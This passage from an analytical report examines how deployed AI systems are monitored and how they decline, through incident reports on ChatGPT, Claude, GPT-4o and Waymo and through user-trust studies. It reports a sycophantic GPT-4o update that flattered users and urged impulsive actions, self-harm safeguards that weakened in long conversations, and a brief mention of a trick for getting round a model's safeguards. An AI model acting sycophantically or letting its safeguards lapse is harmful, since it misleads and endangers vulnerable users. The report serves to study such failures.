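CE = (effect of treatment × share treated after deployment) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

Suppose that treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, and that the alert raises the share of patients who receive it from 5% to 13%. Then CE = (−0.25 × 0.13) − (−0.25 × 0.05) = −0.02, or 20 events prevented per 1,000 patients. The corrected figures are

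- share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated = 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 40%
- sensitivity = 1 − 0.02 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 67%.

In the first line, 0.20 is the observed share and 0.10 is the proportion of patients flagged. In the second line, the first 0.02 is the rate of unflagged events and 0.04 is the observed rate of all events. Both results match the model's true performance.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered risk by 35 points instead of 25, the first figure would be 48%, and the hospital could miss a real decline. Ansari and colleagues tested the method in simulations, where it tracked the true values closely. It currently handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit the ward alert, which made about 12 per patient.

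The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction if the model affects treatment only through its alerts, because nothing then changes for those patients. In the example, 880 of the 900 unflagged patients stay well however many events staff prevent among flagged patients. A fall in this share therefore cannot be a side effect of successful alerts, although it could mean that unflagged patients have become sicker rather than that the model has declined. The share also changes little when the model misses more patients. If it missed 30 instead of 20, the share would fall only from 97.8% to 96.7%.

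Other methods test for feedback directly. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether predictions are changing outcomes, which a hospital can repeat over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several more methods, including one that tries to separate drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. Developers can also design a model from the start to estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends this approach, which ideally uses data from randomised trials.

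None of these methods shows whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing this with a trial that gives a random group of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. In the example, the trial would find 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients with the alert and 60 without. Fosset and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model or the hospital may have changed. They recommend monitoring patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy in the meantime, because an alert can remain accurate after staff stop responding to it.

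## Incident reports: language-model services and driverless cars

A company can publish a report of a failure within days, whereas a trial of a hospital alert can take years. The report may include causes that no outsider could have found, such as a wrong setting on a server. But the company chooses which failures to describe and which figures to give, so these reports are better evidence of how a service can fail than of how often it fails.

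### The 2023 audit of ChatGPT

Without such an account, outsiders can only compare a service's answers on different dates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
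| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Short programs | Ran and passed tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs without extra text | Ran and passed tests | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion surveys | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so GPT-4's lower score was about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5's score rose from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same questions. Scores on the programming problems fell for a different reason. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the website that ran the tests rejected the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved more problems than the March version.

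*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the model's behaviour had changed rather than its ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and developers then adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning. The first version of the audit had used only prime numbers. On 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the apparent loss of skill was largely a change in which answer the model guessed.

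The revised audit partly answers this objection, because it uses equal numbers of primes and composites and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half were probably even, while the critics left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot easy composites and mostly guessed at hard ones. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, usually without writing out the requested reasoning.

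The distinction matters less to a company whose software runs GPT-4's code automatically, because that software would have broken in June even though the code had improved. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so as many as 8.2% may have gone from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. A user who had checked particular answers in March could no longer rely on those checks.

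Chen and colleagues chose the tasks themselves and did not test a stated safety requirement. The task closest to such a requirement was answering sensitive questions, where GPT-4 became more cautious, even when the researchers used a popular trick for getting round its safeguards. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

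*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later outside audit in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper criticises such studies for not stating the smallest change they could reliably detect. Chen and colleagues did measure random variation in GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on the opinion questions. Answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but 27% of the time between the two versions, so chance explains only a small part of that change.

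### Three infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the causes of two periods of decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the computer systems that run the models:

- **Routing.** Some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.
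- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English might suddenly contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.
- **Token selection.** To choose the next token, the software first collects the most probable candidates. It used a fast approximation that sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it.

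| Fault | Began in 2025 | Ended | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Fix released September 4, on all platforms by September 18 | Corrected routing rules |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Reversed the setting and added a test for unexpected characters |
| Token selection | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | Reversed the change and switched to an exact calculation |

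The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of these requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. These figures measure only exposure to the fault, and Anthropic did not publish how much worse the answers were.

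Users noticed the faults first and began to complain in early August, but the company could not tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

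A rare fault is hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of its test questions and fails every misrouted one. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the score falls by only 0.7 points, and detecting that fall with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power takes about 11,000 questions. If 16% are misrouted, 36 questions are enough. Even a large test would miss the fault if its questions did not pass through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use and to making the evaluations more sensitive.

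The faults broke Anthropic's stated commitment to give users the same quality on every platform, and the company admitted that it had not met its own standard for preventing infrastructure changes from affecting outputs. But that commitment is a quality requirement and is not linked to a particular hazard. A customer could still have had a safety requirement, such as a limit on errors in summaries of medical records, and violated it without knowing which summaries came from the wrong servers.

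### Three changes to Claude Code

The second decline came from the harness, the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces it to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and states that the company's API was unaffected.

The first change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Users had complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but the company judged this acceptable in exchange for faster responses. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days, on April 7.

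The second, on March 26, was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. Claude therefore kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. AgingBench measures similar losses of memory. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the deletions made the system reprocess more text.

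This bug lasted 15 days and got past human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code with the surrounding code as context, and only the newer one found the bug.

The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

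Anthropic has since promised to test every change to these instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

The 3% is the only figure for lost quality in the account, and it covers one change on one test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the head of TrustedSec, a security company, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan does not explain how the team calculated this. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. That pattern fits the causes Anthropic gave, but does not show how much each contributed.

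The company's motives are also disputed. According to Nolan, Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong, and many users suspected that it was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic denies that it deliberately makes its models worse. Lower reasoning effort makes answers faster and uses less computing power, so the change is consistent with either motive.

Quality clearly fell, and the deletion bug violated the software's own design, but neither Anthropic nor its critics identified a safety requirement that Claude Code had stopped meeting. The most obvious hazard would be insecure code. Tests by the security company Veracode found a vulnerability in 52% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These figures compare models and don't track Claude Code from week to week, so they cannot rule out a temporary rise in vulnerabilities. But they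 suggest that Claude's code would have failed a security requirement well before March.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

An update can also make a model more popular and less safe. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

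OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Most of the checks before release looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

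This case is closer to a safety violation than Anthropic's are. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI acknowledges that sycophancy can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky actions. However, OpenAI set no measurable limit on sycophancy, and breaking the guideline did not block a release. The safety tests that could block one dealt mostly with malicious users. After the model broke the guideline, OpenAI undertook to test for sycophancy before release and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even if it can't measure them precisely. These commitments turned the guideline into something like a safety requirement.

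### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A stated safeguard can also fail without any update. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when a user may be at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT should give no harmful instructions, respond supportively and direct the person to professional help. The company acknowledges that these safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might mention a crisis hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

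Each such answer violates a safety requirement, because OpenAI has stated what the model must do to prevent serious harm. The statement does not give a failure rate, the length at which a conversation becomes risky, or the dates of the failures. It also does not establish how much of the problem comes from the model becoming less reliable as a conversation gets longer. If a safeguard failed on 0.1% of replies regardless of length, it would fail at least once in 1% of conversations with 10 replies and 26% of those with 300. Long conversations would then contain more failures even though the model never became less reliable.

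OpenAI makes the stronger claim that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Testing this would require comparing the failure rate per reply early and late in conversations, with requests of similar difficulty. The experiments by Laban and Hayashi and by Şenol make such a decline plausible but do not test for it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. A relative reduction does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since an 80% reduction could mean a fall from 10 failures per 10,000 replies to 2, or from 1,000 to 200. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further updates to recognise risk that emerges gradually, so the company was still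 working on the problem almost nine months after its first statement.

### Waymo's crash record and the closed freeway lanes

Driverless cars have clearer rules and better records than language-model services. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its calculations, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and serious injury crashes were 95% less frequent.

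Independent evidence also favours Waymo overall. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers. Waymo did worse in one city, Austin. The company's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later and longer period and exclude crashes without injuries, so both findings may be correct.

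During 2026, the same cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, driving between the cones |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software and resumes freeway driving on June 25 |
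| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, without a final fix |

Waymo described the events up to June in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Rivers describes the autumn incidents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and reports that the new recall covers all 4,488 of the company's cars.

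California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It cited the risk to construction workers and an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The department noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in other states too.

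The ban is consistent with the crash record. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, so they added nothing to the count of injury crashes. Even if each of the 13 incidents in April and May had caused an injury crash, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. The 82% figure is also of little use for judging freeway safety, because Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports both the ban and the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

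This is the clearest violation among the cases. The rule that a car must stay out of a closed lane is specific and protects people working there, and Waymo itself classified the behaviour as a safety defect. Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before release, using a safety framework and a safety case, and uses crash data afterwards to check those decisions rather than as proof of safety. A safety performance indicator that counted entries into closed lanes would have directly tested the claim that the cars stay out of them, which a low crash rate could not do.

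It is less clear that the cars became worse. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts do not show whether the June update helped without figures for how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they met in each period. The cars may have failed to meet the requirement ever since Waymo began freeway service in 2025. Keeping them off freeways removes the danger for now but does not improve their ability to recognise a closure.

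Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights went out. It had already updated the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. An operator therefore needs evidence from the road that a repair works before claiming that the requirement holds again.

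### What companies' own accounts leave out

Anthropic says that it shared more technical detail than usual in 2025 because the faults were extensive and complex. The number of postmortems a company publishes is therefore a poor guide to how many failures it has had, since a company that publishes none may be more reliable than Anthropic or just less open.

User complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations, and complaints are more likely to reveal failures that people can easily see. Users will notice Thai characters in an English answer more readily than a missing security check in a long program. InfoQ quotes a user who warns that when Claude Code runs automatically, a drop in quality may not become apparent until three tasks later. Complaints can also begin before a fault or continue after it ends, and they reflect users' loss of trust as much as the state of the system.

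Outsiders usually cannot repeat a company's diagnosis because they have no access to the old servers or settings. Anthropic itself could not reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. Customers cannot find out whether the fault affected their work in August 2025.

Waymo's record is easier to check, although the company writes much of it. US rules require manufacturers to file recall reports and operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and Waymo publishes the data behind its comparison with human drivers. But the closed-lane incidents involved no collision, so they do not appear in the crash data. The public learned the details from recall filings, the California regulator and passengers. One passenger told CBS News that his taxi had sped up through a construction zone in May while police chased it.

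## Studies of users: does trust follow reliability?

If people relied on a system less as it got worse, a violated requirement would do less harm. In experiments, people reduce their reliance mainly when they quickly learn whether each output was right. Without such feedback, they often follow a bad system as readily as a good one. They can also lose trust in a system that has not changed.

### Ratings, wagers and accepted advice

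Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's prediction and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned which answers were correct and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Researchers can also use this procedure to measure behaviour by counting how often people switched to the AI's answer. In a hospital, the nearest equivalent is the share of recommendations that clinicians override.

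Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, asked people to judge whether an AI's answer was correct and to bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, which made careless answers costly. They treat the size of the bet as a sign of trust, though it is an imperfect one because someone who is sure the AI is wrong can also bet 10 cents.

None of these measures shows whether the trust is deserved. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor accepts its advice in 90 cases chosen at random. Her acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, but she follows about nine of the ten errors and rejects about nine correct answers.

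*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that over-reliance also causes omissions, when people fail to act because a system gave no warning. Acceptance rates don't count these cases because there was no warning to accept or reject.

### Trust after confident errors

Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 297 people 60 questions each. The AI was simulated and the questions were fictional, so participants could not look up the answers. They placed a bet on each question and then learned the correct answer. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. After ten normal questions, some groups saw a run of wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then the AI returned to normal.

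| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

Five errors lowered bets by more than a cent, and 45 normal questions did not restore them. More errors did not lower bets further but kept reducing earnings, because people became worse at judging when the AI was right. People may have learned to read high confidence as a sign of error, which it no longer was once the AI had recovered.

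Some of this caution was reasonable, since participants could not know that the fault was over. Trust did not recover during the sessions, but they lasted less than seven minutes on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether trust would recover over months. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

In another version, the AI made its confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, where the AI was as good as before. A fall in trust is therefore a poor guide to which of a system's contracts has failed.

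Experiments with robots show that trust can recover even if the machine does not improve. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured trust nine times, with a trust-breaking event before the fifth measurement. By the ninth, trust had nearly returned to its earlier level (7.89) among people who had received an explanation from the robot, but had reached only 6.21 among the rest. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in the robot's competence recovered only partly after an apology. Partial recovery is arguably safer, because an apology is not evidence that the robot will do the job properly next time.

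### Learning with and without feedback

In ordinary use, people rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. With some students, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and with others it argued for a wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

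This table gives the share of students who adopted the model's answer in that fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Students | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 420 in all | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, without feedback | | No | 38% | 48% |

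Experiment 1 also had a group for whom the model was right half the time, and 80% of that group adopted its last answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Experiment 3 also assigned students to feedback at random, which makes it the best test of feedback. The 10-point gap in Experiment 3's last row could easily be due to chance.

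Feedback protected students from a model that had always been wrong, but not from the first error of a model that had been right four times. In that case, 67% of students gave up a correct answer. Users of a system that has just begun to decline are in the same position, because its past success makes its first failures more persuasive.

Students' ratings also did not match their behaviour. Without feedback, students in Experiment 2 rated the bad model as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as a model proved reliable.

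A hospital where labels arrive eight weeks late resembles the condition without feedback, although clinicians know far more about their patients than these students knew about physics. The researchers had also told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. Its ability to argue mattered a good deal, since conversations in Experiment 3 persuaded 42% of students and a one-line hint persuaded 17%. A drifted risk score is more like the hint, because it presents no argument.

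### Declines that users miss

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested whether physicians can detect a decline in an AI's reliability while they work. Its 48 participants assessed cases in four blocks as the AI became less reliable. Their average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, a small change compared with the differences between participants. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned a decline unprompted, and 18 reported one when asked directly about changes.

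Half the participants assessed each case alone before they saw the AI's recommendation. Their confidence in these assessments fell too, although the assessments did not get worse. They may have blamed themselves for some of the AI's errors, and if so, they would have had little reason to report a fault.

A system that becomes less reliable can also make its users less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results seriously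 weaken a hospital's safety argument if it relies on radiologists to catch the AI's errors, though 30% is a much higher error rate than a hospital would expect of a working product.

Wrong feedback had a smaller effect in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where it lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who also trusted the AI less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found the opposite failure in some of them, where clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors even though the system was performing within its expected range.

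### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Trust may also fall because people come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The study covers 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

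For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, so they could still tell better answers from worse ones.

The rise also appeared among repeat voters, whom the researchers identified by network address, so a change in who voted does not explain it. Harder prompts are a more plausible explanation, but probably only a partial one, because the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single message, though the records did not include the text of the prompts. Voters may have raised their standards as better models appeared, or they may have become better at spotting flaws. The votes are consistent with both.

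Voting on one answer also differs from deciding to rely on a system. Still, these models would have met any contractual requirement for accuracy on a fixed test, while a provider that tracked only the "both are bad" votes would have seen a decline.

### What surveys of developers measure

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (Rowe, 2025, *Survey*). The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that active distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Over the same year, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%. Models improved in that time, so trust probably fell because developers had higher standards or more experience of the tools' mistakes, rather than because the tools became less reliable.

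The 2026 survey seems to show a dramatic recovery. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31%. But the question had changed. "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents," it now asked, "as part of your workflow?" The 14,304 respondents chose from these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
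| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts the output when they can easily check it, and these people may not rely on the AI much. Only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. The 2025 baseline is also uncertain, since ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both 29% and 33% for trust that year. The answers therefore do not show whether trust rose or fell in 2026. Answers to a separate question, on whether developers view AI tools favourably, changed less: 72% did in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026.

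The respondents are not the same people each year, and Our World in Data points out that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily use may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, has surveyed developers about what work they would hand over to AI. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変”*, a Japanese news report, says the share willing to let AI write application code rose from 18% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, while the share willing to leave code review entirely to AI rose less, from 33% to 43%.

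Some developers do not always check AI-written code, even though they do not fully trust it. *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), published by @IT, reports on a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. At least 48% of respondents therefore did not fully trust the code and did not always check it.

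### Overrides and complaints as a monitoring signal

Overrides and complaints arrive long before many labels do, so it is tempting to use them in place of labels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends that hospitals watch for clusters of clinician overrides, IT tickets and incident reports, and have senior staff separate drift from random variation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists human feedback and user activity among the inputs to a monitor, but distinguishes a property such as accuracy from a proxy for it.

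An override rate depends on the users as well as the system. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, and clinicians normally override half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Total overrides | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 50 |
| System declines | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 100 |
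| System declines, users less alert | 200 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| System unchanged, users more suspicious | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 50 |

The override count is 140 both when the system gets worse and when clinicians lose trust in an unchanged system. If clinicians grow less alert as the system gets worse, overrides fall below their original level even though they accept three times as many errors. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* links alarm fatigue to frequent, unspecific alerts. This fatigue makes the count even harder to interpret, because staff who dismiss nearly every alert will dismiss good and bad ones alike.

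Reviewing a sample of overrides would distinguish the two cases that had 140 overrides each, because clinicians were right in 71% of overrides when the system's performance had declined and 36% when it had not. Finding the 150 errors that nobody questioned would require reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations.

Complaints are also biased, partly because they respond to news about a product. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that the share of Reddit posts describing a decline in performance rose by 9.3 percentage points after the release of GPT-5. Some of these users may have been right, since the model had changed, but the share of posts expressing disappointment with an overhyped release rose by nearly as much. Users also seldom describe a problem as a decline. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classified only 1.83% of the problems that users reported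 with language models as performance degradation. Users may not know what to blame, either. In the weeks before Anthropic's 2026 postmortem on Claude Code, many assumed that the fault was their own, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). People who stop using a product altogether also stop complaining about it.

A provider can correct for users' rising standards by keeping an old version running unchanged and asking users to judge it and the new version without knowing which is which. In the Chatbot Arena data, Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it from each model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 models they checked would have appeared to be getting worse.

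## Surveys of practice: how organisations monitor deployed systems

Users often don't notice when a system gets worse, so organisations that rely on these systems need another way to check them. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check their systems, as do about half of the respondents in one survey of companies. Few surveys cover how often organisations check or what happens afterwards.

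### How many hospitals monitor

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2024 answers, which came from 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals. Among the 1,587 that used predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few of their models after introducing them, and 58% had done so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", so about 3% had apparently done nothing.

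These figures probably overstate how common continuous monitoring is. Hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data, and one type of evaluation was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that had checked every model once, a month after switching it on, could truthfully answer "all models". Such a check might have found little wrong with the ward alert in Kopanitsa's study, because the alert's performance declined over many months.

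Monitoring also depends on a hospital's resources. Among hospitals that belong to a larger group, 62% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals.

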